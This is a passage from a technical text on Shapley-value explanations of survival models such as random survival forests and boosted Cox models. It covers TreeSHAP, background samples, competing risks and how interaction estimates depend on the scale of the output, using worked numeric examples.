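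For neural networks, Langbein and colleagues found in 2025 that GradSHAP(t), a gradient-based version, balances speed and accuracy better than sampling. It does not work for forests, because their predictions change in steps and have no useful gradient. For forests, the computation can instead be sped up by using the structure of the trees.

### What local accuracy guarantees

Local accuracy allows the software check described earlier, in which the attributions plus the average prediction must equal the forest's own prediction at every time point. This check can't show whether each share is estimated precisely, because the steps in any single order always add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction. For example, sampling only the order "smoking first" would give −0.15 and −0.25, which add up to the correct total even though both shares are wrong. Repeating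 the calculation with new random orders or subsets and comparing the results shows whether the sample was large enough.

Krzyziński and colleagues measured the gap between the sum and the prediction in simulated data. It was on the order of 10⁻⁷ and grew over time, which they attributed to the difficulty of predicting late times, when many people are censored. That is unlikely to be the reason, since the measure compares the explanation with the model's own prediction and does not involve outcomes. The measure also divides the gap by the size of the predicted survival probabilities, which fall over time, so a constant rounding error would appear to grow.

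Even an exact Shapley value does not measure how much the prediction would change if the feature changed. The smoker with diabetes has an attribution of −17.5 points for smoking, but the forest's prediction would rise by 40 points, from 0.2 to 0.6, if the same patient did not smoke. The attribution is smaller because it compares the patient with a population in which half the people smoke, and because it divides the extra harm from having both features between the two. To find the prediction for a changed patient, an analyst should change the feature and run the forest again.

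Both numbers describe the forest, not necessarily the effect of smoking on survival. The forest may have learned the wrong pattern or may use one feature as a marker for another. The competing-risks benchmark gives the example of chemotherapy. Doctors give it to patients with more severe disease, so a model can attribute a higher risk to it even if it helps.

### From a curve to one number

To rank the features behind a prediction, Krzyziński and colleagues reduce each curve to the area between it and zero:

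ψ_j = ∫ |φ_j(t)| dt, from time 0 to the last event time.

Taking the absolute value stops positive and negative phases from canceling. In the earlier example of a treatment that protects at first and harms later, early survival was 90 percent with treatment and 67 percent without it, and later survival was 41 and 55 percent. If half the patients receive the treatment, a treated patient has attributions of about +0.12 early and −0.07 later. When both phases last equally long, the signed average is only 0.02, but the average absolute value is 0.09. However, ψ does not show the direction of the effect, and random fluctuations add up too. A useless feature can have an importance slightly above zero but never below it, so negative values cannot be used to judge the size of the noise, as they can with permutation importance.

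survex integrates |φ| over time with respect to a weight function w(t), by default t/t_k, where t_k is the last time point. This default only divides the area by the length of the follow-up, so the result is the plain average of |φ| over time. Late times get no extra weight, and the ranking is the same as without the weight function.

The length of follow-up changes the ranking. For the earlier patient, the operation adds 0.10 to the cumulative hazard H in the first month, while smoking adds 0.04 every year. Over T years, the area is about 0.10·T for the operation and 0.02·T² for smoking, so smoking ranks above the operation only if follow-up is longer than five years.

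Another choice of weights can reverse the result again. Suppose the follow-up lasts ten years, but 80 percent of the deaths happen around six months and the rest around eight years. The plain time average is 0.10 for the operation and 0.20 for smoking. If each time is weighted by its share of the deaths, smoking falls to 0.08 and the operation has the larger attribution. Averaging the attributions at survex's default time points gives something close to this weighted average, because those points are evenly spaced quantiles of survival, which lie close together when many people die. The plain average suits a question about the whole follow-up, and the weighted average suits one about the times when patients die.

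### From one patient to a global ranking

A global ranking has to average the absolute values of the attributions over many people. The table gives the attributions for all four groups in the smoking and diabetes example.

| Group | Smoking | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | +0.125 | +0.175 |
| Smoking only | −0.125 | +0.225 |
| Diabetes only | +0.175 | −0.175 |
| Both | −0.175 | −0.225 |
| Average | 0 | 0 |
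| Average absolute value | 0.150 | 0.200 |

The signed attributions average zero for both features, although the forest relies on both. Diabetes ranks first by absolute value. Nonsmokers with diabetes have a prediction of 0.6, exactly the average, because their attributions for smoking and diabetes are far from zero but offset each other.

To rank features over the whole follow-up, the software averages the absolute Shapley values over people and integrates over time. The order of these two steps does not affect the result.

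Rare features rank low by average absolute attribution, even if they greatly change the predictions for the people who have them. Suppose a mutation carried by 1 percent of patients lowers predicted survival by 50 percentage points, and a feature that half of patients have lowers it by 5 points. If the effects simply add up, the average absolute attribution is 0.010 for the mutation and 0.025 for the common feature. The survex package can plot every person's attribution, which makes the few extreme values visible.

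A Shapley ranking also doesn't use the observed outcomes. It measures how much each feature changes the forest's predictions, whereas permutation importance measures how much the feature improves their accuracy. If a forest has overfitted a noise feature, its predictions will vary with that feature, which will then have a positive Shapley importance even though it doesn't help predict outcomes for new patients.

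### Choosing the background sample

Every attribution is a comparison with the background sample, so the sample's composition affects the results as much as its size. Suppose an analyst explains the prediction for the smoker with diabetes using background patients from a diabetes clinic, half of whom smoke. The average prediction is then 0.4, smoking gets −0.2 and diabetes gets zero, although diabetes was the more important feature before. Both explanations are correct, but the earlier one explains why the patient's outlook is worse than that of the general group, and the new one explains why it is worse than that of other people with diabetes.

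*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) demonstrates the same point with a model that sums its inputs. A feature with the value 3 gets an attribution of 3 if the background is a row of zeros, but about −2 if the background values are drawn evenly between 0 and 10.

A small background sample makes attributions unstable. If the forest's predictions of five-year survival have a standard deviation of 0.25 across patients, their average over a random background sample has a standard error of 0.08 with ten people, 0.025 with 100 and 0.008 with 1,000. The attributions must add up to the patient's prediction minus this average, so their sum has the same error. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) measured the instability for a neural network trained on intensive care records. The variance of the attributions for age fell from 153 with 100 background cases to 22 with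 500 and 11 with 1,000, and vital signs and blood values followed a similar pattern. Computing time is proportional to the size of the background sample, so 1,000 people take ten times as long as 100.

Examples in software documentation often use far smaller samples. SuperSurv's *Interpreting the Black Box with SHAP & survex*, a tutorial for an R package that combines survival models, explains four patients against a background of ten and warns that these settings only illustrate the workflow. Its SurvSHAP(t) code passes those four patients to survex as the reference data. Each patient then contributes a quarter of the background average, so the attributions add up to only three quarters of the difference between that patient's predicted survival and the average for the other three.

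### Late times and normalized curves

At late times few people remain under observation, so each leaf's estimate depends on a few deaths. The death of the last person at risk in a leaf adds 1 to that leaf's cumulative hazard. Attributions at these times explain the forest's prediction correctly, but the prediction is unreliable. The integral makes this worse because it weights every year equally, however few patients remain. If all deaths but one occur within five years and the last occurs at 15 years, two thirds of the integration period contains only one death. It is better to end the integral and the plot while a reasonable share of patients is still at risk, and to choose that time before looking at the attributions.

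Krzyziński and colleagues also propose normalized curves, which divide each attribution by the sum of the absolute values of all attributions at that time. The results lie between −1 and 1, so they are easier to compare across times and models. But normalization hides how large the effects are. In the first week of a study, when nearly everyone is alive, a model's two features might have attributions of 0.0004 and −0.0001. After normalization these become 0.8 and −0.2, which makes the first feature's effect look large. Normalized curves should therefore be shown alongside the original ones.

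Very small attributions can also change sign by chance. In one of the paper's simulations, a noise feature had practically no effect on the hazard, but for 48 percent of people the forest's attributions for it were positive during part of the follow-up and negative during another part. A change of sign is evidence that a feature's effect reverses only if the attribution curve is clearly above zero at some times and clearly below zero at others.

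### Competing risks

When patients can die of several causes, the competing-risks benchmark uses a method called CifSHAP(t) to divide the cumulative incidence of each cause among the features. The calculation is the same, except that the probability of having died of cause k by time t replaces S(t). Attributions can be negative or positive, but their sum plus the average prediction must be a probability between 0 and 1.

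These attributions are harder to interpret because the cumulative incidence of one cause also depends on the others. Suppose the hazard of cancer death is 0.1 per year for everyone, and a feature raises the hazard of cardiovascular death from 0.1 to 0.3. The probability of dying of cancer within five years falls from 32 to 22 percent, since more people die of cardiovascular disease first. The feature gets a negative attribution for cancer death even though it doesn't lower the hazard of cancer death. An analyst should therefore look at the attributions for all causes together.

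In two neural networks trained on the benchmark's breast cancer data, the average contribution of chemotherapy status to the predicted incidence of breast cancer death was positive among patients who later died of breast cancer and negative among those who died of other causes. The benchmark paper presents this as a sign that a feature can contribute differently across competing events. A simpler explanation is that the groups differed in treatment. Of those who died of other causes, 95 percent had not received chemotherapy, compared with 69 percent of those who died of breast cancer. The negative average may mostly reflect the absence of chemotherapy, which these models associate with a lower risk.

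### Repeated measurements

Many patients have blood tests at every visit, and some models update their predictions each time. An explanation has to show which measurement mattered and when it was taken. *DynSHAP* (Anokhina, Jürß and Liò, 2026) divides the past into time bins and treats each feature in each bin as a separate player. With 18 features and ten bins there are 180 players, too many for exact calculation, so the method uses the two estimators described above.

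A patient's successive measurements resemble each other, so filling in one visit from another patient's record can produce an implausible history. A second version of DynSHAP instead fills in the visit with values predicted from the previous bin. On simulated data, this halved the typical error for one neural network, from 0.0064 to 0.0032, but doubled it for another, from 0.0135 to 0.0273. Random numbers did slightly better for the second network, with an error of 0.0265, although the method beat them on a measure less sensitive to large errors.

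*DynSurvX* saves computing time by working in two stages. It first treats each feature's whole history as one player and keeps only the important features. It then divides those features' histories into time windows and repeatedly splits the most important windows. This took 41 to 80 percent less computation than WindowSHAP, an earlier method that attributes predictions to time windows. In the simulated data, the explanations came closest to the theoretical importance for the model that predicted best. The paper acknowledges that the first stage can drop a feature that matters strongly but only briefly, because the feature can look unimportant over its whole history.

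## Computing Shapley values from the trees

Sampling feature orders or subsets treats the forest as a black box, so the attributions are slow to compute and differ slightly from run to run. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee introduced in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), avoids sampling by computing exact Shapley values from each tree's splits, its leaf values and the number of training cases that reached each node.

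### A tree with two splits

Suppose a survival tree has 100 training patients. The first split puts the 60 patients aged 60 or younger in a leaf and sends the 40 older patients to a second split, which separates 30 nonsmokers from 10 smokers. The cumulative hazard H at five years is 0.2 for the younger patients, 0.5 for older nonsmokers and 1.3 for older smokers. We want to explain the prediction for a 70-year-old smoker.

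If TreeSHAP reaches a split on a known feature, it follows the patient's branch. If the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and weights each by its share of the training cases. This gives a prediction for every subset of known features:

| Known features | Calculation | H at five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.3 | 0.40 |
| Age | 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1.3 | 0.70 |
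| Smoking | 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1.3 | 0.64 |
| Both | 1.3 | 1.30 |

Age adds 0.30 if it becomes known first and 0.66 if it becomes known second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.48. Smoking adds 0.24 if first and 0.60 if second, so its Shapley value is 0.42. The two values sum to 0.90, the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction.

An older shortcut, the Saabas method, follows only the patient's own path and credits each split with the change in the average prediction. Here it gives age 0.30 and smoking 0.60, which reverses the ranking. Because it considers only the order in which the tree splits, it tends to favor features near the leaves. The 2018 paper illustrates this problem with two models of disease risk. The first predicts 80 for people with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. The second adds 10 points for anyone with a cough, and its tree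 splits on cough first. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, then for a person with both symptoms, the Saabas value of cough falls from 40 in the first model to 25 in the second, although the second model relies on cough more, while the Shapley value rises from 30 to 35.

### All subsets in one pass

Listing every subset works for two features but not for 39. TreeSHAP avoids this by working leaf by leaf. Only the features on the path to a leaf affect that leaf's weight, and each contributes one factor to it. If the feature is unknown, the factor is the share of training cases that took the branch toward the leaf. If it is known, the factor is 1 when the patient's value leads to the leaf and 0 when it does not.

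For the leaf of older smokers, the factor for age is 0.4 if age is unknown and 1 if it is known, a change of 0.6. The factor for smoking is 0.25 or 1, an average of 0.625. The leaf therefore counts toward the attribution for age with a weight of 0.6 × 0.625 = 0.375. The same calculation for every leaf gives:

| Leaf | H at five years | Weight for age | Weight for smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or younger | 0.2 | −0.600 | 0 |
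| Over 60, nonsmoker | 0.5 | 0.225 | −0.525 |
| Over 60, smoker | 1.3 | 0.375 | 0.525 |

Multiplying each leaf's H by its weight and adding the results gives 0.48 for age and 0.42 for smoking, as before.

On longer paths, the algorithm must also track subset sizes, because the weights in the Shapley formula depend on them. As it moves down the tree, it keeps a list with one entry for each possible number of known features and updates it at every new feature. At a leaf, it undoes each feature's update in turn to find that feature's weight. If a path splits on the same feature twice, the algorithm undoes the first update before making the second.

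The list has at most about D entries, where D is the depth of the tree, and a leaf has at most D features to remove. Each leaf therefore takes about D² steps, and a forest of T trees with L leaves each takes O(TLD²) time. Enumerating the subsets of M features takes O(TL·2^M) time. Ignoring constant factors, a forest like the one in the heart failure example, with 1,000 trees of 150 leaves, 39 features and an assumed depth of 12, takes about 22 million steps instead of 8 × 10¹⁶.

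In the 2018 paper, explaining one prediction of a boosted model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Explainable AI for Trees* that sampling methods would need almost two days of processor time to reach low noise on their kidney disease data with 333 features.

### From one number to a survival curve

In a survival forest, each leaf holds a cumulative hazard curve H. The leaf weights depend on the patient and the splits but not on the leaf values, so the algorithm can explain the prediction at any time by using each leaf's value of H at that time. If H at one year is 0.05, 0.2 and 0.3 in the three leaves, age gets an attribution of 0.13 and smoking 0.05. Age accounts for most of the patient's excess risk at one year, but the two features contribute almost equally at five years.

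The R package treeshap uses this method. Its source file *R/unify_ranger_surv.R* builds a separate copy of the forest for each time point, and the package runs TreeSHAP on every copy, so a study with 127 distinct death times takes 127 runs. A program could instead compute the weights once and multiply them by the whole curve in each leaf. Until a program does this, an analyst can save time by choosing a few time points in advance.

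Shapley values are linear, and a forest's H(t) is the average of its trees' H(t), so averaging the trees' attributions gives the forest's attributions exactly. The same holds for the summed risk score, because a sum over time points is also linear. treeshap adds up H over the death times in each leaf and runs the algorithm once on the totals. Linearity would also give exact attributions for survival curves from randomForestSRC and scikit-survival, which average the trees' Kaplan–Meier curves, if the leaves held those curves instead of H.

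SuperSurv applies the same property to whole models, combining their attributions using the weight it gives each model. The result is exact only if the combined prediction is a weighted average on the scale being explained.

The ranger package averages H across trees before converting it to a survival curve. This conversion is non-linear, so averaging the trees' Shapley values does not give exact values for the curve, and treeshap's explanations of these curves are only proxies. Lundberg and colleagues note that there is no simple way to adjust Shapley values exactly for a non-linear transformation of the output.

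They use an approximation that compares the patient with one background person at a time. It computes the attributions before the transformation, then rescales them to add up to the difference between the two people's transformed predictions. In the example tree, the patient's H is 1.1 higher than a younger nonsmoker's, with 0.7 due to age and 0.4 to smoking, and predicted survival is 55 percentage points lower. Dividing the 55 points in the same proportion gives −35 for age and −20 for smoking. The exact values, which are easy to check for a single tree, are −38 and −17, so the approximation gets the total right but the division slightly wrong. An analyst who needs exact attributions of ranger's survival probabilities has to compute them from the forest's final predictions, using the slower methods of the previous section.

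### Boosted Cox trees

The trees in a gradient-boosted Cox model add up on the log-hazard scale, so TreeSHAP is exact on that scale and needs only one run per patient. An attribution of 0.3 means the feature multiplies the hazard by exp(0.3), about 1.35, at all times, relative to the reference.

Lundberg and colleagues added the Cox objective to the boosting library XGBoost to analyze a US health survey. Their data covered 14,407 people, 4,785 of whom died during about 20 years of follow-up, and the final model had 6,765 trees of depth 4 or less. TreeSHAP handles a model of this size easily, but the results are not directly comparable with those from a survival forest. The boosted model's attributions divide a log-hazard and the forest's divide a cumulative hazard, so the same feature can rank differently even if both models predict similar survival. Converting the boosted model's output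 to a survival probability is again a non-linear transformation, so TreeSHAP is not exact for that probability.

### Equivalent trees with different attributions

The version of TreeSHAP described so far is path-dependent, because it fills in unknown features with the training shares along the tree's paths. This makes the result depend on the order of the splits. Suppose that half of the 60 younger patients in the example smoke. A second tree could split on smoking first and then on age in both branches, with leaves that give every patient the same prediction as before. The attributions for the 70-year-old smoker nevertheless change:

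| Method | Age | Smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, age split first | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Path-dependent, smoking split first | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Interventional, either tree | 0.54 | 0.36 |

The difference comes from the correlation between age and smoking. When only age is known, the first tree uses the share of smokers among older patients, which is 25 percent. The second tree splits on smoking before age, so it uses the share among all patients, which is 40 percent.

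Interventional TreeSHAP fills in unknown features from a background sample, as SurvSHAP(t) does, so its results do not depend on how a tree arranges its splits. Sampled attributions may therefore still differ from path-dependent ones however many samples the software draws.

Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, give an example in which even the sign changes. Two trees make identical predictions, but the path-dependent value of the same feature is 4.25 in one and −1.25 in the other, while the interventional value is 1.5 in both. More training data would not remove the discrepancy. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) presents two equivalent trees that score nearly the same on the usual splitting criteria, so training could produce either one almost equally easily. Path-dependent TreeSHAP still picks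 different top features for the two trees on at least 27 percent of the data points.

A forest usually contains trees with both split orders, and it averages their attributions. This average depends on settings such as the number of features considered at each node, so two forests with nearly the same predictions could have different path-dependent attributions.

The size of the problem varies with the data. When features are independent, the two versions agree apart from sampling error. Liu and colleagues compared the path-dependent approximation with a consistent method, using boosted trees on regression datasets. For California house prices, the path-dependent approximation underestimated the average effect of latitude by 43 percent, whereas estimates from only 50 or 100 background cases were within 4 percent. *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree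 Ensembles* (Campbell, Roder and colleagues, 2021) found the two versions nearly identical, at least compared with how far both were from the paper's own method.

Both versions of TreeSHAP can credit a feature that the tree never used for the patient. In the first example tree, a 50-year-old smoker lands in the younger leaf without passing the split on smoking, yet path-dependent TreeSHAP gives smoking an attribution of 0.12, because smoking would raise the prediction if the patient's age were unknown. Campbell and colleagues propose the Eject rule, which stops at the first split on an unknown feature and returns that node's average value, so features off the patient's path get zero. But whether a feature is on the path also depends on the tree's layout. The second example tree splits on smoking first, so smoking is on everyone's path. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*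 shows that Eject, too, can give different answers for equivalent trees.

Interventional values are the better default for explaining what a forest predicts. Computing them requires a background sample and takes O(TRL) time for R background people. With 200 people, the forest in the earlier example takes about 30 million steps, roughly as many as the path-dependent version. With all 2,231 patients as background, it takes 11 times as many. Newer algorithms, such as Liu and colleagues' FastPD, process the background once and reuse the results for every patient. However, FastPD's worst-case running time grows exponentially with tree depth, so it suits shallow boosted trees better than the deep trees of a survival forest.

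### Faster algorithms

Research on the path-dependent version has mostly tried to remove the factor D². *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) reports that some methods replace it with D but need a preparation step that grows exponentially with depth. Linear TreeSHAP avoids this step by rewriting the calculation as polynomial arithmetic, but rounding errors can build up. In the *QuadraSHAP* (2026) benchmark, which includes trees up to 100 levels deep, Linear TreeSHAP was about 4 to 20 times faster than TreeSHAP on five text datasets.

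Quadrature-TreeSHAP starts from another formula for a feature's Shapley value. If each of the other features is known with probability p, the feature's expected contribution is a function of p, and the average of that function over p from 0 to 1 is the Shapley value. In the example, age adds 0.30 if smoking is unknown and 0.66 if it is known, so its expected contribution is 0.30 + 0.36p, which averages 0.48.

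For a path with d distinct features, this function is a polynomial of degree at most d − 1. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard method of numerical integration, can average such a polynomial exactly from its values at a few fixed points. Eight points are enough for paths with up to 16 distinct features. On longer paths, Wettenstein and colleagues found that the error was no larger than rounding error. Because the number of points stays at eight, the work per node no longer depends on the depth of the tree.

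On 12 boosted models, the method ran 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor, with a median of 3.84. It remained accurate in a test where TreeSHAP became unstable beyond a tree depth of 32. The developers have merged it into XGBoost for the release after version 3.2.0, so boosted Cox models will benefit without changes to the user's code. Survival forests fitted with ranger will benefit only if treeshap or another package adopts the algorithm.

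### Why gradients do not help

Gradient methods, which are popular for neural networks, measure how the prediction responds to a tiny change in each feature. In a tree, the gradient is almost always zero. The 70-year-old in the example would stay in the same leaf at 70.1, and the prediction changes only when age crosses 60, where the gradient does not exist.

Adding up gradients along a path from a reference person to the patient does not solve this, because the gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps in H. H rises from 0.2 for a younger nonsmoker to 1.3 for the 70-year-old smoker, so the attributions should sum to 1.1, but they would sum to 0.

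Wettenstein and colleagues explain that the "gradients" *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) computes for decision trees are with respect to the probability that each feature is known, not the feature's value. In the example, the expected contribution of age, 0.30 + 0.36p, is such a gradient, and it is smooth even though the tree is not.

### Software support

For ranger survival forests, treeshap can explain the summed risk score, H(t) or the proxy for S(t). It does not accept forests trained on categorical features, so the analyst must convert them to numbers before training. It computes path-dependent values, using the dataset the analyst supplies to count the cases at each node. If the analyst requests a time before the first death, when H is zero, the code incorrectly uses the value at the first death.

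Since version 1.2.0, released in October 2023, ModelOriented's survex package can call treeshap for its SurvSHAP(t) curves. The regression method remains useful for survival probabilities from ranger because it works with the forest's actual predictions. survex can also explain scikit-survival models through a link between R and Python.

Python users have fewer choices for survival forests. The shap library includes TreeSHAP for many tree models, including XGBoost, but an error message that a user posted on GitHub shows that its tree explainer did not support scikit-survival's random survival forest. The release notes from version 0.43 (October 2023) to 0.52 (May 2026) do not mention adding support. The library's sampling methods still work because they need only a function that returns predictions.

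By default, the shap library's interventional version may use only a subsample of the background data, and Liu and colleagues report a limit of 100 cases. Since version 0.52, the library has logged a message when it does this. An analyst who passes 2,000 patients as background may get attributions relative to only 100 of them. Comparing the average prediction that shap reports with the forest's average over all 2,000 would reveal the difference.

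## Telling real interactions from effects of the scale

Shapley values don't show joint effects separately. In the smoking and diabetes example, they split the extra harm of having both between the two features, so neither attribution shows that this harm exists. Software can report it as a separate interaction, but the result depends on the output being explained. For example, two features can interact strongly on the survival scale and not at all on the log-hazard scale.

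### One Cox model, three answers

In an example Cox model with no interaction term, features A and B each multiply the hazard by 4, and the baseline cumulative hazard H is 0.1 at some time. The interaction contrast is the value for people with both features, minus the values for people with only A and people with only B, plus the value for people with neither. It is zero if the effects of A and B add up.

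| | ln H | H | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2.30 | 0.1 | 90.5% |
| A only | −0.92 | 0.4 | 67.0% |
| B only | −0.92 | 0.4 | 67.0% |
| Both | 0.47 | 1.6 | 20.2% |
| Interaction contrast | 0 | 0.9 | −0.23 |

On the log scale, A adds 1.39 whether or not a person has B. On the cumulative hazard scale, A adds 0.3 without B and 1.2 with B. On the survival scale, A lowers the probability by 23 percentage points without B and by 47 with B.

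If A multiplies the hazard by a and B by b, the contrast on the H scale is H₀ · (a − 1) · (b − 1), which is zero only if one of the features has no effect. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* (2020) proves more generally that two risk factors with multiplicative effects always do more harm together than the sum of their separate harms. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, if two factors both cause an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both. Whether A and B interact therefore depends on the scale.

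The contrast of −0.23 matters for some decisions, such as who should get a drug when doses are scarce. A drug that removed A would save twice as many lives among patients with B as among those without it. But the contrast does not show that A and B interact biologically, or that the model found a pattern a simple Cox model would miss.

The survival contrast also changes over time, although the hazards in this example are proportional:

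| Baseline H | Contrast in ln H | Contrast in H | Contrast in survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.09 | −0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4.5 | +0.34 |
| 1 | 0 | 9 | +0.33 |

Early on, most people with one of the features are still alive, so the second feature can lower survival a lot. Later, either feature alone has brought survival close to zero, so the other can hardly lower it further. A plot of this interaction would cross zero when the baseline H reaches about 0.22. A clear change of sign in a single feature's attribution suggests that the effect really reverses, but a change of sign in an interaction on the survival scale does not.

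Genetics has the same problem. In *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) used the UK Biobank, a large British health study, to examine whether genetic scores have different effects in men and women. For height, they found a highly significant interaction (p = 2 × 10⁻²⁹) that was no longer significant when they analyzed the logarithm of height (p = 0.09). Across 32 traits, 23 percent of 188 significant interactions with sex lost significance on the log scale, and 46 percent did so under some power transformation. For testosterone, the interactions largely remained under every transformation they tried.

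*The geometry of G × E* (Sadowski, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) shows that the sign of an interaction can help reveal its origin. If a change of scale always curves in the same direction, the interactions it creates have predictable signs. The change from ln H to H curves upward, so it creates a positive interaction between two harmful features and a negative one between a harmful and a protective feature. An interaction with the opposite sign must have another source. No change of scale that preserves the order of values can remove a crossover, where a feature helps one group and harms another.

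### Separating main effects, interactions and time

In 2026, Langbein and colleagues studied which survival outputs show the true structure of the effects. Their framework, SurvFD (Survival Functional Decomposition), expresses the prediction at each time as the sum of the average prediction, a main effect for each feature, an interaction for each pair of features, and so on up to all features together. Each effect is either constant or changes over time.

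If the four groups in the example are equally common and the output is H, the average prediction is 0.625. Averaging over B with A present gives 1.0, so having A has a main effect of 0.375, and so does having B. A person with both has an H of 1.6, which leaves an interaction of 1.6 − 0.625 − 0.375 − 0.375 = 0.225. This is a quarter of the 0.9 contrast because SurvFD compares each person with the average, not with people who have neither feature.

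The theory assumes that the true hazard is a baseline multiplied by exp(G), where G is a sum of main effects and interactions that may change over time. On the log-hazard scale, SurvFD correctly identifies which effects are constant and which change over time if the features are independent and G either has no interactions or is linear in the features and their products. If G has no interactions, the main effects can have any shape.

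The proof for the linear case also centers every feature at zero. This matters because whether a main effect counts as constant can depend on how the analyst codes the features. Suppose G consists only of an interaction that grows over time between two yes-or-no features, A and B, and half of all people have each feature. If the features are coded 0 and 1, having A raises the log-hazard by half the interaction on average, so A appears to have a main effect that grows over time.

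With curved effects, the separation can fail even for centered features. Langbein and colleagues give the example G = x₁² + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂²t, where the x₁² term is constant over time and all features have mean 0 and variance 1. Since x₂² averages 1, the interaction adds x₁t to the main effect of x₁, so that effect changes over time. If only one interaction in G changes over time, its time dependence can spread to the effects of the features within it but not to those of larger groups of features.

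On the hazard and survival scales, an interaction can also spread to larger groups of features. Suppose A and B have an interaction that changes over time, and C has a constant effect and no interactions. C multiplies the hazard, so its absolute effect depends on the hazard level set by A and B. SurvFD of the hazard therefore shows a time-varying main effect for C and a time-varying three-way interaction, neither of which is in the true log-hazard. The paper also proves that a Cox model with independent features and no interaction terms always shows interactions on the hazard and survival scales. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, a 2026 study of brain tumors, avoids this problem by measuring interactions between tissue images and gene activity on the log-risk score.

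### Adding pairs to Shapley values

SurvSHAP-IQ, the companion method by Langbein and colleagues, estimates interactions from a model's predictions. For features i and j, it takes a set M of other known features and computes the interaction contrast

v(M, i, j) − v(M, i) − v(M, j) + v(M),

where v is the average prediction when only the listed features are known. It averages this contrast over all sets M, giving each set size equal weight. Each feature's individual effect is then its ordinary Shapley value minus half of the pairwise terms it belongs to. The individual and pairwise terms still add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average.

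For the person with both features, A and B each have an ordinary Shapley value of 0.4875 on the H scale. With pairwise terms, each feature gets 0.375 and the pair gets 0.225. As with SurvSHAP(t), repeating the calculation at every chosen time point produces curves.

### Ten simulated scenarios

To test the theory, Langbein and colleagues simulated ten scenarios, each with 1,000 people, three independent features and a constant baseline hazard. Five scenarios have linear effects and five have curved ones. Some scenarios in each group also have interactions or effects that grow over time, or both. They first computed exact attributions from the true functions for one randomly selected person.

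In the linear scenario without interactions, the log-hazard attributions were −0.52, −1.90 and 0.38, close to the values of −0.51, −1.93 and 0.39 obtained by multiplying the person's features by the true coefficients. For the same person, the pairwise terms were practically zero on the log-hazard scale but clearly nonzero on the hazard and survival scales.

The curved scenarios show time-dependence spreading to main effects. Without interactions, the squared effect of x₁ gives this person a constant log-hazard attribution of 0.25. When another scenario adds interactions to the same squared effect, including one between x₁ and x₃² that grows over time, the attribution for x₁ changes over time and averages −0.29. In the linear scenario with a constant interaction, the paper reports an interaction of −0.72 for this person, but the stated coefficient of 0.2 implies 0.16. The reported value would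 fit a coefficient of −0.9.

The researchers then trained a Cox model without interaction terms and a gradient-boosted Cox model on 800 of the people in each scenario and tested both models on the other 200. The table shows five of the scenarios.

| Scenario | C-index, Cox | C-index, boosted | Integrated Brier score, Cox | Integrated Brier score, boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no interaction | 0.759 | 0.742 | 0.143 | 0.152 |
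| Linear, constant interaction | 0.725 | 0.780 | 0.173 | 0.149 |
| Linear, interaction grows over time | 0.673 | 0.780 | 0.202 | 0.145 |
| Curved, constant interactions | 0.655 | 0.697 | 0.162 | 0.149 |
| Curved, one interaction grows over time | 0.658 | 0.702 | 0.169 | 0.151 |

The Cox model does better when its assumptions hold, and the boosted model does better when there are interactions. In the curved scenario with constant interactions, the C-index is 0.70 for the boosted model and 0.66 for the Cox model. The paper reports that the boosted model's survival attributions in this scenario resemble the true ones.

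This is limited evidence that the method recovers interactions from fitted models. The comparison is visual and uses the survival scale, where interactions appear even when the log-hazard has none. The boosted model also assumes proportional hazards, so it cannot learn an interaction that grows over time, even if it ranks patients well.

### The eye cancer model

The same ambiguity affects the paper's main medical example, a boosted model of survival with uveal melanoma, an eye cancer. The model has 100 trees of depth four and uses nine features. Trained on 150 patients, it reached a C-index of 0.758 on 77 others. Its most important features are age, largest tumor diameter and mitotic rate, a measure of how fast cells divide. A small diameter and a low mitotic rate each raise predicted survival, but their interaction is negative. Langbein and colleagues suggest that the two features are partly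 redundant in the model.

The Cox example produces the same pattern with no redundancy. Suppose a small diameter and a low mitotic rate each divide the hazard by 4, starting from an H of 1.6. Either one alone raises survival from 20 to 67 percent, a gain of 47 points. Both together raise it to 90 percent, a gain of 70 points instead of 94, because survival cannot exceed 100 percent. The interaction contrast is again −0.23. A boosted Cox model adds up its trees on the log-hazard scale, so the researchers could have checked for redundancy by computing the interaction on that scale.

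Even a negative interaction on the log-hazard scale would not be conclusive. Aghilar, Roccotelli and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* that a single signed score for a pair mixes redundancy, synergy and what each feature contributes alone. The Shapley interaction index, which SurvSHAP-IQ uses for pairs, can also spread a three-way effect over the pairs.

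### What pairs cost

The regression that estimates Shapley values from sampled subsets can also estimate pairwise terms, but it needs more subsets than terms. Ten features have 10 individual and 45 pairwise terms, which is why the estimates were unstable with only 64 subsets. The 39 features of the heart failure data have 780 terms in total. The time taken by part of the regression grows with the sixth power of the number of features, so doubling the features makes that part 64 times slower.

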